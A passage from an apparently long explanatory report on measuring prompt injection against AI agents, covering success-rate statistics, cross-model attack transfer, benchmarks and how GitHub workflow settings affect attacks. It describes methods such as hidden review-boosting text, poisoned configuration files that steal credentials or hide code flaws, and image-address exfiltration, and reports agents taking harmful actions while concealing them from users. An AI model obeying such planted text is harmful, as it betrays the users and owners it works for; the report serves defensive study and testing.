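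Showing that an attack rarely works takes many more runs. If all *n* runs fail, the upper end of the Wilson interval is 3.84/(*n* + 3.84). It takes 73 failures in a row to bring that down to 5%, and 381 to bring it down to 1%.

For the same reason, one failed attempt to reproduce an attack is weak evidence that the original report was wrong or that the vendor has fixed the flaw. An attack that works 60% of the time will still fail on 40% of attempts.

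A percentage alone doesn't show how small a test was. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface had a success rate of 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with additional safeguards. These figures match 11 out of 14 and 8 out of 14, rounded, and Anthropic's later version of the test has 14 scenarios. If the reported test also had 14, the apparent benefit of the safeguards is a difference of three scenarios.

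The card for Opus 5 reports a test of a safeguard that inspects what an agent's tools return and flags text that looks like an injected instruction. The safeguard probably had little effect in this test, which used another model, Claude Mythos 5. Attackers succeeded at least once in 11 of 40 coding scenarios with the safeguard on, compared with 8 of 40 with it off, but the share of individual attempts that succeeded was slightly lower with it on (0.41%, compared with 0.45%). Successes were rare, and chance probably determined which scenarios had one.

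### Success rates by number of attempts

The Opus 5 card gives success rates for one attempt and for many. The message can change between attempts, so the rates measure what a persistent attacker can achieve, which depends only partly on whether the same message works again.

The Gray Swan benchmark uses ready-made attacks. Against Anthropic's Opus 5, an attacker had a 0.2% chance of succeeding in one attempt and a 2.0% chance within 15. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version of OpenAI's model at the time, the chances were 3.1% and 20.0%. For two other versions of GPT-5.6, the 15-attempt figures were 30.4% and 43.9%. If attempts were independent, Sol's 3.1% would imply a 38% chance within 15 attempts, nearly twice the measured figure. Anthropic ran its own models without additional safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had some, so the conditions did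 not obviously favour Claude. However, Anthropic was comparing its own product with its rivals' on a benchmark it had helped to build.

Anthropic's other three tests use attackers who refine their attacks, and they differ in what they allow:

- **Coding.** An automated attacker built by Gray Swan gets 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. It has already practised on these scenarios against earlier models.
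- **Computer use.** The same tool attacks an agent that operates a graphical interface. It optimises its attacks directly on the 14 test scenarios and again gets 200 attempts at each.
- **Browser use.** The attacks come from professional red-teamers, people who attack a system in order to test it. They get ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios, all chosen so that the agent is certain to see the attack.

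The table gives results for Opus 5 with extended reasoning on and no additional safeguards. The last column shows what the formula would predict if all scenarios were equally difficult.

| Test | Attempts per scenario | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with at least one success | Predicted by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 (33%) | 67% |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 (7%) | 66% |
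| Browser use | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 (9%) | 31% |

Successes were most concentrated in the computer-use test, where about 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario. In each of the other 13 scenarios, all 200 attempts failed. In the browser test, about 48 attempts succeeded, all in 11 of the 129 scenarios. The success rate was over 40% in those 11 scenarios and zero in the other 118, for an average of 3.70%. An attacker targeting this model would therefore gain more from finding a scenario where attacks work than from repeating attempts in one where they don't.

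Anthropic calls the conditions of these three tests "deliberately permissive". Real attackers usually can't practise on the exact deployment they are targeting, and every extra attempt makes it more likely that someone will notice. This is a fair reason to expect lower success rates against a single, well-watched target. It applies less to an attacker who sends one message to each of ten thousand people, because each person sees only one attempt. Anthropic also notes in the card that a single text planted on a public page can reach every agent that reads it.

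The coding test may also overstate how well the newest models resist attacks. On the same scenarios, attacks on Opus 4.8, the predecessor of Opus 5, succeeded in 7.03% of attempts, more than twelve times the rate for Opus 5. Some of that improvement is surely real, because Opus 5 also did far better on computer use, where the attacker optimised its attacks on the test scenarios. But the coding attacker had developed its attacks against older models. If Opus 4.8 was one of them, the attacks were tailored to its weaknesses rather than to those of Opus 5.

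The result that attracted the most attention came from the browser test, where no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in any of the 129 scenarios when Anthropic turned on auto mode, its strongest set of safeguards. Auto mode checks what comes in from the agent's tools and blocks tool calls that look dangerous. These safeguards seem to deserve most of the credit, because no attack succeeded against Claude Mythos 5 with auto mode on either, while 29.7% of attempts succeeded without it. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* instead credited the model, and treated the result as a possible solution to the problem.

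A result of zero out of 129 also does not show that the true rate is zero. The Wilson interval goes up to 2.9%, and if one situation in a hundred were vulnerable, a test of this size would still find none about 27% of the time. The ten attempts per scenario add less than they seem to, because results from one scenario are weak evidence about any other.

These results are a few months old and predate the GPT-6 series, Gemini 4 and Anthropic's Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, describes that model as similar to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it reports, but warns that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions. Smaller models may be weaker. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched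 Anthropic's frontier models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use, but was less resistant than Opus 5.5 and the mid-sized Sonnet 5.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark, mostly because of attacks in graphical interfaces.

Old attacks now fail so often against the best models that many tests are no longer useful for comparing them. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models have already saturated the commonly used tests, meaning their scores have almost no room to improve. OpenAI responded by training another model to find new attacks. Anthropic dropped an older Gray Swan benchmark for much the same reason.

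A zero on a saturated test is therefore weak evidence that a model is immune. The security company PromptArmor advertises its benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, as the only one known to have recorded a successful attack on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. If so, every other benchmark reports an attack success rate of zero for that model, and each zero is accurate for the attacks in that benchmark.

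## Whether an attack on one model works on another

A stranger who emails the tenant usually can't tell which model the tenant's assistant runs on. The stranger may have developed the message on a different model, perhaps one that anyone can download for free and test in private. The attack then works only if the message transfers to the tenant's assistant. People who read about a demonstration have a similar problem, because the researcher may have attacked a different model from the one in the readers' own product.

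An attack's exact wording can transfer to another model, and so can the general approach behind it. Researchers test the wording by replaying a fixed attack on other models, but to test the approach they have to write new messages that use the same idea. A failed replay doesn't show that a model resists the approach, because the model might ignore the stranger's email as written but obey a reworded version. Most published figures are for exact wording, which is easier to measure.

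### How to read a transfer matrix

Researchers often report transfer in a matrix. Each row is a source model, used to develop the attacks, and each column is a target model, on which the researchers replayed them. In *Give a Positive Review Only*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) produced a small matrix for AI systems that review scientific papers. They hid instructions in 100 conference papers, in white text that software could extract but readers wouldn't notice. An AI attacker revised the instructions for up to three rounds to maximise one reviewing model's score. The team then tried the best instructions for each model on the other two. The table gives average scores out of 10.

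| Attack developed on | Gemini 2.5 Pro's score | DeepSeek's score | GPT-5's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 7.03 | 7.06 | 5.73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.00 | 9.84 | 6.77 |
| DeepSeek | 8.82 | 10.00 | 5.88 |
| GPT-5 | 9.12 | 9.78 | 7.96 |

Each row shows how well attacks made for one model work on the others, and each column shows how one model responds to the different attacks. The diagonal shows the results of each attack on the model it was made for. The DeepSeek attack gave DeepSeek a perfect score but barely changed GPT-5's. The GPT-5 attack raised all three models' scores by more than two points, although GPT-5 was the hardest of the three to influence.

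Each model in this experiment also wrote the attacks on itself, so the results don't establish that attacks on a resistant model carry over to weaker ones, or that attacks on a weak model don't carry over to resistant ones. The GPT-5 attack may have done well on other models because GPT-5 was the best writer, rather than because it was the hardest target. Zhou and colleagues would need to have one model write all the attacks to separate the two explanations.

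Most matrices contain success rates instead of scores. A cell of 60% means that 60% of the attacks that worked on the source model also worked on the target. Each row has its own denominator, because more attacks succeed on a weak source than on a resistant one. A single transfer rate is therefore hard to interpret if the source and target aren't given. Zou reports in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that 15–50% of attacks from an earlier competition worked on other models. Where an attack falls in that range could depend on its source and target.

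### The Gray Swan competition

Dziemian and colleagues analysed a competition that provides a much larger matrix. Over three weeks, 464 participants attacked 13 models from nine companies on a platform run by Gray Swan, competing for $40,000 in prizes. The 41 scenarios covered agents that use tools such as email (18), coding agents (15) and agents that operate a graphical interface (8). Each scenario began partway through a conversation, just before the agent read something that the participant could partly write, such as a product review or a code comment. The harmful action was always related to the agent's existing task.

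In 32 scenarios, an attack succeeded only if it caused the harmful action and kept it out of the agent's visible reply. Seven others checked only the action, and two checked only the reply. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The check on the reply accounts for some of that gap. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply passed the check in just over half of those. Opus 4.5 took the harmful action in 1–3% of attempts, and its reply passed in about a quarter of those. Under these rules, an attack can therefore fail to transfer even when the second model takes the harmful action, because the model mentions it to the user.

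After the competition, the organisers selected up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in total. They ran these on all 13 models and on two others, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Kimi K2 without extended reasoning. They left out the attacks on graphical interfaces for four models that can't process images.

| Attacks that had beaten | Number of attacks | Success on Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
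|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | At least 50% | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | Over 10% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% | Over 10% on each |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

The 44 attacks that had worked against Opus 4.5 succeeded on 44–81% of tries against every other model. But the attacks that had worked against Qwen3 VL, an open model from Alibaba, succeeded 0% of the time against Opus 4.5 after rounding, or at most once in 276. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* says attacks transferred from more robust models to less robust ones, "but not the other way around". CAISI helped with the analysis, so its summary is not independent confirmation.

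That summary fits the two extremes of the table better than the middle. Of the 454 attacks from GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4, 1–5% worked on Opus 4.5. That is between 5 and 23 attacks, and an attacker who can easily replay the whole collection needs only one to work.

The rerun also gives an overall rate for each target, from 2.5% for Opus 4.5 to 53% for Qwen3 VL, but these rates depend heavily on the mix of attacks. Of the 2,679 attacks, 935 came from three of the more vulnerable models and only 44 from Opus 4.5. A collection with equal numbers from each model would contain more of the attacks that transfer widely, so most of the rates would probably be higher. The organisers also included in each model's rate the attacks that had already succeeded against it. For Opus 4.5, these account for at least 22 of the roughly 67 successes behind its 2.5% rate.

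### When an attack fails on its own source

Many attacks failed when the organisers reran them on the same model they had originally worked on. In the Claude and GPT families, at least half succeeded again, similar to the rate for the more vulnerable models. Some of the failed attacks had probably succeeded the first time by luck.

Because of these failures, it is fairer to compare each of the other cells in the matrix with the diagonal than with 100%. Suppose a set of attacks succeeds on 60% of reruns on its source model and 45% of runs on another model. Changing the model lowers their success rate by only a quarter, whereas a comparison with 100% would suggest a loss of more than half.

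Dziemian and colleagues ran each attack only once on each model and warn that this may be unreliable. Averaging over hundreds of attacks removes much of the randomness from a cell, but a single run can't show whether a particular attack transfers.

### Why attacks on resistant models transfer better

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack has to exploit a more fundamental weakness to beat a well-trained model, and that other models share this weakness. They may be right, but there is a simpler possible explanation. If attacks differ only in strength, and models differ only in how strong an attack they can resist, then an attack that beats a more resistant model will also beat less resistant ones, while an attack that beats a less resistant model may fail against more resistant ones.

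Differences in strength can't be the whole explanation either. If they were, and luck played no part, every attack that beat Opus 4.5 would also beat every weaker model, but the actual figure was 44–81%. Individual models also have their own weaknesses. Zhou and colleagues found that one fixed instruction raised GPT-5's review scores by 0.82 points, but adding a second instruction cut the effect to 0.20. The same combination was the most effective fixed attack on DeepSeek, at 2.80 points, so the order of those attacks by strength differs between the two models.

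The choice of scenarios may exaggerate the asymmetry in the Gray Swan data. Participants beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results (the other four were a pilot), but they beat Opus 4.5 in only 13. The 44 attacks that beat Opus 4.5 therefore come from a small group of scenarios in which any model may be easy to attack. A fairer test would compare them with attacks that beat Qwen3 VL in the same scenarios.

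The matrix lists each attack under the model it beat, but the attacker may have developed it on several. Participants could switch between models and reuse what had worked, so an attack listed under Opus 4.5 may have first succeeded against a weaker model. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that this reuse may have inflated the transfer rates.

### An asymmetry that comes from division

A benchmark for web agents seems to confirm the pattern. Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested six models on imitations of six popular websites, including Gmail, Amazon and LinkedIn, in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*. They combined 18 everyday tasks with 35 attack texts to make 630 cases. An attack counted as successful if the agent clicked a planted button or link, which is an early stage in most real attacks.

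Attacks succeeded 13% of the time against GPT-5, the least vulnerable model, and 43% of the time against DeepSeek-R1, the most vulnerable. Of the attacks that beat GPT-5, 88.8% also beat DeepSeek-R1, but only 26.0% of the attacks that beat DeepSeek-R1 also beat GPT-5. Korgul and colleagues conclude that attackers can develop attacks on the most robust agent and expect them to work on weaker ones.

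But unlike the competition, this benchmark used the same 630 cases on every model. The published percentages imply these counts:

| | Succeeded on GPT-5 | Failed on GPT-5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded on DeepSeek-R1 | 71 | 202 | 273 |
| Failed on DeepSeek-R1 | 9 | 348 | 357 |
| Total | 80 | 550 | 630 |

Both transfer rates describe the same 71 cases, which make up 88.8% of the 80 successful attacks on GPT-5 and 26.0% of the 273 on DeepSeek-R1. Any two models with different attack success rates would produce an asymmetry like this, even if their weaknesses were unrelated. If they were unrelated here, about 43% of the attacks that beat GPT-5 would also beat DeepSeek-R1, because 43% of all attacks do, and about 13% of those that beat DeepSeek-R1 would also beat GPT-5.

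The real figures are about twice as high in both directions. Attacks succeeded against both models in 71 cases, when chance alone would produce about 35. This is good evidence that the models share weaknesses, but the overlap is symmetrical.

Some of the overlap comes from the web pages' design. Buttons worked much better than links, accounting for 77 of the 80 successes on GPT-5 and 191 of the 273 on DeepSeek-R1. If half the cases used buttons, this difference alone would raise the expected overlap from 35 to about 47. The rest of the overlap must have other causes, such as easy tasks or persuasive texts.

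Attacks can also transfer widely from a model that is not robust. Attacks on Llama 4 Maverick succeeded 17% of the time, the second-lowest rate. On average, 70% of the attacks that worked on it also worked on another given model, compared with 69% for attacks that worked on Claude Sonnet 3.7. But Llama 4 Maverick completed only 22% of its ordinary tasks when it was not under attack, while Sonnet 3.7 completed 83%. Llama 4 Maverick may have avoided many attacks because it was bad at using websites. High transfer from a model shows that few attacks succeeded on it, which can happen for reasons other than robustness.

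The cause of the asymmetry may not matter to an attacker, because an attack that beats a resistant model is more likely to work on other models either way. But such an attack is also harder to find. In the Gray Swan competition, one success took about 200 attempts on Opus 4.5 and about 12 on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Weak models as practice targets

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) collected attacks on two fairly weak models, then replayed them on others that were mostly newer or larger. The Gray Swan attacks mostly failed to transfer in this direction. In two rounds between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 people attacked a simulated email assistant running on either Microsoft's Phi-3-medium or OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. They had to get it to send a specified email without setting off its defences. They couldn't see the assistant's output, but they learned which stages each attack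 had passed. In the first round, less than 1% of submissions passed every stage.

In the replays, an attack counted as successful if it produced the unauthorised tool call.

| Target model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 47.0% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 32.0% |
| GPT-5 with high reasoning | 22.8% |

These rates are far above the 0% for Qwen3 VL's attacks on Opus 4.5. Meta had trained SecAlign to resist prompt injection, and attacks had succeeded against it less than 5% of the time on earlier benchmarks. Attacks developed on a weak model can therefore seriously threaten a stronger one.

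The two sets of attacks had different requirements, so their results are less contradictory than they look. In the main *LLMail-Inject* task, the agent only had to send a short, harmless email, and the replays did not require it to hide this from the user. The Gray Swan attacks had to cause a clearly harmful action and usually conceal it. A model may send an unnecessary email fairly readily but refuse to put a backdoor in someone's code.

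The replays also don't directly test the asymmetry, because they combine the attacks on Phi-3 and GPT-4o-mini into one rate for each target. Participants found GPT-4o-mini harder to beat, and attacks on it usually needed a misleading context that seemed to fit the assistant's task. Direct instructions often worked on Phi-3. Separate rates for the two sources would show whether the attacks on GPT-4o-mini transferred better.

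Abdelnabi and colleagues also tried the attacks on a simple coding agent built on GPT-4o, and the success rate fell from 58% to 37%. Both tests used the same model, so the drop came from the change in harness and task.

Models don't always rank in the same order of vulnerability under different attacks. Gray Swan's later benchmark replays attacks that had worked across several models, so its scores for new models are transfer rates. On that benchmark, Sol was the least vulnerable of the three versions of GPT-5.6, followed by Terra and then Luna. OpenAI's own indirect injection tests produced the reverse order, with average attack success rates of 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The differences in OpenAI's tests are small, but someone choosing the safest of the three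 would pick Sol based on Gray Swan's results and Luna based on OpenAI's.

### Whether the competition's rates are an upper bound

Dziemian and colleagues call their success rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are in a single turn, because participants had advantages a real attacker would usually lack. They could read the whole conversation before writing the attack, and they knew the exact tool call that would count as success. Someone attacking the tenant's assistant would first have to find out how it identifies the landlord's email. The organisers had also asked vendors to switch off the filters that normally protect some of the models.

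These are good reasons to expect the same people to do worse against a real product. But the rates are averages over every attempt, including many by beginners and many that were never likely to work, so an attacker who already has a successful message is likely to do much better. When the organisers reran the 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, at least half succeeded again on that model, compared with an average success rate of 0.5%.

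An attacker can also exceed these rates by making more attempts. Only one in 200 of about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 worked, but they succeeded in 35% of the scenarios.

The bound doesn't cover attacks that unfold over several turns. Participants could plant one piece of text, and the agent had one turn to respond. A real attacker might send the tenant a second email that builds on the assistant's reply to the first. The evidence that extra turns help comes mostly from jailbreaking. VentureBeat reports a test by the company Promptfoo in which the jailbreak success rate on GPT-5.2 rose from 4.3% to 78.5% over several turns. The increase could be much smaller for prompt injection, because someone who plants text in an email often can't see each answer and reply to it, as a jailbreaker can.

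Uneven effort makes the absolute success rates harder to interpret, though it probably did not determine how the models ranked. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, so their skills and habits had a large influence on the results. Gemini 2.5 Pro received 19,600 attempts, many more than Opus 4.5. But the organisers hid the models' names, most models had 130–160 attackers each, and models with more attackers did not have clearly higher success rates.

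Ten of the 13 models ran without extended reasoning, though many people would use it in practice. The only direct comparison is for Kimi K2, on which replayed attacks succeeded 30% of the time with reasoning and 35% without it. A comparison on one model isn't enough to show how reasoning would affect the others.

### The same approach in different words

An approach can still work when it is reworded, although the size of its effect may vary. Zhou and colleagues tested three versions of one instruction on DeepSeek, using 50 papers. The average score was 7.11 without an attack and between 7.60 and 8.76 with one, depending on the wording. A researcher who tried only the weakest version would have concluded that the approach had little effect.

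Some approaches also appear across many models and tasks. Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of successful attacks, with nearly the same text within each group. The largest contained 63 attacks across 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine models. In four of the five groups, all the attacks came from one person. That person may have found a weakness that many models share, or may have tried the same template everywhere. The groups include only successes, so they don't show how often each template failed.

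Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* has a similar limitation, because it counts winning attacks, which doesn't give a success rate. Lambda, a cloud computing company, ran a competition with the University of California, Berkeley, and found that a meaningful share of the 1,433 winning attacks it examined used the same approach against agents doing very different jobs, such as approving expenses and ordering supplies. This is a good reason to test an agent on attacks from outside its own field.

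Dziemian and colleagues labelled failed attempts as well as successful ones, so they could calculate success rates for general strategies. The rates for 27 strategies ranged from 1.6% to 4.3% per attempt, a narrower range than the 0.5% to 8.5% across models. On average, the choice of model made more difference than the choice of strategy. However, most attempts combined several strategies, and the most successful strategies differed between model families.

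Abdelnabi and colleagues tested whether attack approaches carry over to new models. They sorted successful attacks from their challenge into 12 families and had GPT-5.4 write 500 new messages based on them. Of these messages, 90 (18%) worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 10 (2%) worked on GPT-5.2. The messages were first drafts, so these rates don't measure how well the approaches would work for someone who kept improving the messages.

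## Whether an attack survives a change of product or settings

Two mail products that run on the same model can respond differently to the stranger's email. One might let the model read every message in full and change a notice's status on its own, while the other might show it only senders and subject lines, or ask the tenant to confirm each change.

Much of the evidence about such differences comes from software development. Programmers keep code in repositories on sites such as GitHub, where a stranger can report a problem (an issue) or propose a change (a pull request). GitHub Actions runs automated workflows in response. Thousands of these workflows now pass the stranger's text to an AI agent, which might label the issue or review the proposed code. The workflows' configuration files are often public, so researchers can copy a workflow and find out which settings affect whether an attack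 works.

### Six conditions around the model

The attacker first has to be able to start the agent. According to *PromptPwnd*, Daelman's December 2025 report for the security company Aikido, Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents for GitHub run by default only when someone with permission to change the repository triggers the workflow. An owner can turn this protection off, for example to have the agent sort every new issue.

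The agent also has to see the planted text. *Beyond the Payload* (2026), a study of coding agents working in poisoned repositories, records separately how often the agent opened the planted file and how often the attack succeeded once it had. In all four combinations of agent and model, attacks succeeded most often, and agents warned the user least often, when the user asked the agent to run the project's tests.

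Harnesses differ in which sources they present to the model as trusted. Coding agents usually load certain repository files as standing instructions from the owner, so a line in one of those files carries more authority than the same line in a bug report.

If the model follows the injected instructions, the damage depends on the credentials the agent holds. The GitLost demonstration reached private repositories only because the agent had access to a whole organisation's code. A sandbox, which limits the files and programs an agent can use, may keep some credentials out of reach, and network limits may stop the agent from sending them out. A person may also have to approve the workflow before it starts, or an action before it takes effect.

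### The same model in different harnesses

*Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) reports an experiment that changed only the harness. The same Claude Opus model worked on an identical repository containing a malicious setup instruction. It detected the problem in 10 of 10 runs in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and in 9 of 30 runs in GitHub's Copilot CLI.

The paper attributes Claude Code's better result to a checkpoint that comes before anything runs, whereas Copilot CLI runs the instruction and reports afterwards. On another variant of the attack, Copilot CLI's security-minded prompt did better. The two harnesses differ in many ways, so the experiment is stronger evidence that the harness mattered than that any one feature was responsible.

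Commercial products may stop some attacks that work on a simple research agent. *CARI* (2026) tested attacks on a research agent, mini-swe-agent, and then on two products running the same models. The success rate fell from 84.7% to 61.3% in Codex with GPT-5.4-mini, and from 98.0% to 58.7% in Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The averages obscure large differences between goals. Attacks for two goals, one of which was erasing the record of the agent's actions, still succeeded every time. For two others, changing file permissions and adding a login key, the success rate fell to zero in both products. The attacks whose success rates fell most had spelled out security-sensitive operations, so the wording, rather than the goal, may have caused the drop. *CARI* acknowledges that this comparison can't separate the two explanations.

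Other attacks still work well on a different product. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) describes attacks developed on the OpenHands agent framework and replayed on other frameworks running the same Qwen model. Reported success rates on one of these, Pi Coding Agent, ranged from 46% to 98%.

*Trojan Horse* (2026) swapped models and harnesses separately and concluded that the model mainly determines an agent's security, while the harness only adjusts it. When the researchers took poisoned repositories that had worked on one agent and replayed them on another, 36% to 63% still worked, depending on the attacker's goal.

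Whether the model or the harness appears to matter more depends on which ones a study includes. The model will seem decisive if the study compares one that usually resists injected instructions with one that readily follows them. The harness will seem decisive if only some of those tested require permission.

### Eleven attacks on live workflows

Isbarov and colleagues tested many of these conditions on GitHub itself. For each run, their GitInject software creates a temporary repository, installs a workflow, plants the attack text and lets GitHub start the agent. It then checks what happened and deletes the repository.

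The researchers tried eleven attacks on five workflows built on Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and the independent agent Cline. The attacks aimed to steal credentials, expose a list of private repositories, run up the owner's bill, or make a code reviewer overlook a planted security flaw. A program usually checked the repository to determine whether an attack had succeeded. For the planted flaws, a language model judged the agent's review, and the researchers checked every verdict by hand. They also ran the reviewer without the attack text to confirm that it normally found the flaw.

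Not every attack applied to every workflow, so the team tested 23 pairings of an attack with a workflow. Of these, 15 succeeded on at least one model, which is a poor guide to how any particular model would do. Every provider's agent fell to at least one attack that the team rated as high severity.

The most informative comparison kept the model, the workflow and the attacker's content the same and changed only where the agent encountered that content. It was either in the description of a pull request, which the agent reads as part of its task, or in a configuration file added by the same pull request, which the harness loads as if the repository's owner had written it. The comparison covered nine models and two attacks, one to steal a credential and one to hide a flaw. Across the 18 combinations of model and attack, the attack worked only through the configuration file in 10, through both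 channels in four, through neither in four, and never through the description alone.

Where the attack was placed mattered much more than how it was worded. The team had a model write ten new versions of each attack and tested them on Claude Sonnet 4.5. All of them worked in the configuration file, but none did in the description.

Whether the attacks worked still depended on the model. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both configuration-file attacks, although older models from the same companies had followed them. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed both. All three companies have since released newer models.

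Whether attacks succeed more often through a more trusted channel can depend on the harness. *ClawSafety* (2026) compares three channels on the agent OpenClaw. Averaged over several models, attacks succeeded 69.4% of the time through skill files, which the agent treats as system instructions, 60.5% through email and 38.4% through web pages. But when Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran in another harness, Nanobot, attacks succeeded more often through email than through skill files (62.5% against 50.0%). Sonnet's overall rate changed much less, from 40.0% in OpenClaw to 48.6% in Nanobot, so comparing only the overall rates would miss the reversal.

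### Three platforms and seven settings

Isbarov and colleagues also repeated two of the attacks on Claude Code using GitLab, a rival of GitHub, and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The table gives the number of successes in five runs.

| Attack and channel | GitHub | GitLab | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide a flaw, configuration file | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Hide a flaw, description | 0 | 0 | 1 |
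| Steal a credential, configuration file | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Steal a credential, description | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Someone who had tested only GitHub and GitLab would have concluded that the description was a safe channel. The researchers suspect that the Hugging Face agent doesn't separate the owner's instructions from a stranger's description, but they didn't examine its internals. They also wrote the GitLab and Hugging Face workflows themselves, so they weren't testing either company's own AI products.

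In another experiment, they kept each workflow and its model the same and changed one or more settings. They ran the nine attacks that arrive by pull request, and also five ordinary reviews to check whether each change made the workflow less useful to its owner.

| Change to the workflow | Attacks that still worked (of 9) | Ordinary reviews completed (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 |
| GitHub access token not saved to disk | 6 | 5 |
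| Fewer tools for the agent | 5 | 4 |
| Markdown files removed before the agent starts | 3 | 4 |
| The three changes above together | 2 | 4 |
| Agent runs only for trusted authors | 0 | 4 |
| Agent can advise but not merge code | 9 | 4 |

Each attack depends on particular conditions, and removing one of them can stop it completely. A standard GitHub component saves the token to disk by default. Turning this off takes one line and blocked three attacks without affecting ordinary reviews. Removing the agent's tools prevents it from merging bad code by itself, but didn't help against the attacks that hide a flaw, because an agent needs no tools to leave something out of a review. Its reviews can still mislead the person who does the merging.

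All nine attacks were known to work on the original settings, so the figures aren't success rates for attacks in general. The filter for trusted authors stopped all nine because they came from outsiders.

The researchers used the vendors' published GitHub workflows unchanged, except for the trigger of the Gemini workflow. GitHub normally withholds a repository's stored secrets from a workflow started by an outsider's pull request, but the new trigger supplies them. Google documents this option with a security warning. One attack stole the Gemini key, which the workflow would not have had under the default trigger. The other Gemini attacks by pull request may also depend on the change, because the agent uses that key to reach its model.

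It is less clear how an outsider would have started the Claude and Codex review workflows. Those agents need keys too, and Daelman says that by default neither runs for people without write permission. The inventory of tested workflows lists a relaxed setting for Claude's issue workflow but not for either review workflow. The results are good evidence of what these agents do once they run on hostile text, but an owner would need to check the trigger settings separately to know whether a stranger could start them.

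GitHub can also require a maintainer, one of the people who run the repository, to approve each outsider's workflow before it starts. Isbarov and colleagues left this setting out because they were studying fully automatic review. A maintainer who withheld approval would stop every attack they tried, but an approved workflow would run under the conditions they tested. The protection therefore depends on how well the maintainer can spot hostile text before approving the workflow.

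### Why a simulator can agree more and detect less

Simulating a workflow takes fewer resources than running it, so Isbarov and colleagues checked how well simulators predict the live results. They wrote ten attack tasks for this setting and added them to three existing simulators: AgentDojo, InjecAgent (another prompt injection benchmark) and ToolEmu (in which a language model imitates the tools). Combining these tasks with five models and two user requests gave 100 possible cases, 69 of which could run in all three simulators and the live system. Attacks succeeded live in 14 of those 69 cases and failed in the other 55.

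| Simulator | Real attacks predicted | Real attacks missed | False alarms | Failures predicted | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 4 | 10 | 8 | 47 | 73.9% |
| InjecAgent | 0 | 14 | 0 | 55 | 79.7% |
| ToolEmu | 0 | 14 | 0 | 55 | 79.7% |

AgentDojo had the lowest overall agreement of the three, but it was the only one that detected any successful attacks. InjecAgent and ToolEmu predicted failure every time, so they were right 80% of the time because 80% of the attacks failed. Their higher agreement therefore doesn't show that they can predict which attacks will succeed.

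AgentDojo's predictions weren't very useful either. It predicted failure in 57 cases, but the attack worked live in 10 of them (18%), only slightly below the 20% success rate across all cases. It predicted success in 12 cases and was right in 4.

The simulators missed attacks because they lacked things that exist on a real GitHub machine. One attack depends on the saved access token, which a hijacked agent can't find in a simulator, so the simulator records the attack as a failure. AgentDojo raised false alarms because it doesn't reproduce two protections in the real sandbox, which removes some secrets from the agent's environment and blocks connections to outside sites.

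These error rates depend heavily on the choice of tasks. Six of the ten relied on features that only a live machine has, two relied on protections that only a live machine enforces, and two were controls that a simulator can represent properly. More controls would have lowered all three simulators' error rates. The researchers give a 95% confidence interval of 45% to 88% for AgentDojo's miss rate, but this treats the 69 cases as independent. They come from only ten tasks, so the real uncertainty is larger. The researchers also note that none of the simulators was built to imitate GitHub's machines, and that a simulator with the missing features would do better.

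Live tests can also mislead if they launch the attack from an account a real attacker wouldn't have. Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggested that the team try planting instructions in a test's error message. The attack worked in all five runs from the repository owner's account. From an outsider's account, the workflow never started, because it checks a field that GitHub leaves empty for outside contributors. The team dropped the attack, which a simulator would have reported as a serious vulnerability.

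Realistic testing also reveals attacks that testers would not find in a simulator. The real sandbox and network limits defeated three simpler attempts before the team discovered the attack that uses the saved token. In 2023, Johann Rehberger disclosed an attack on ChatGPT that relied on an ordinary feature of the chat program, automatic image loading. The planted text got the model to put private data into an image's address, and loading the image sent the data to the attacker. A simulator that looked only at the model's tool calls would have missed this attack because the chat program loaded the image.

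### Copies of coding assistants and the real ones

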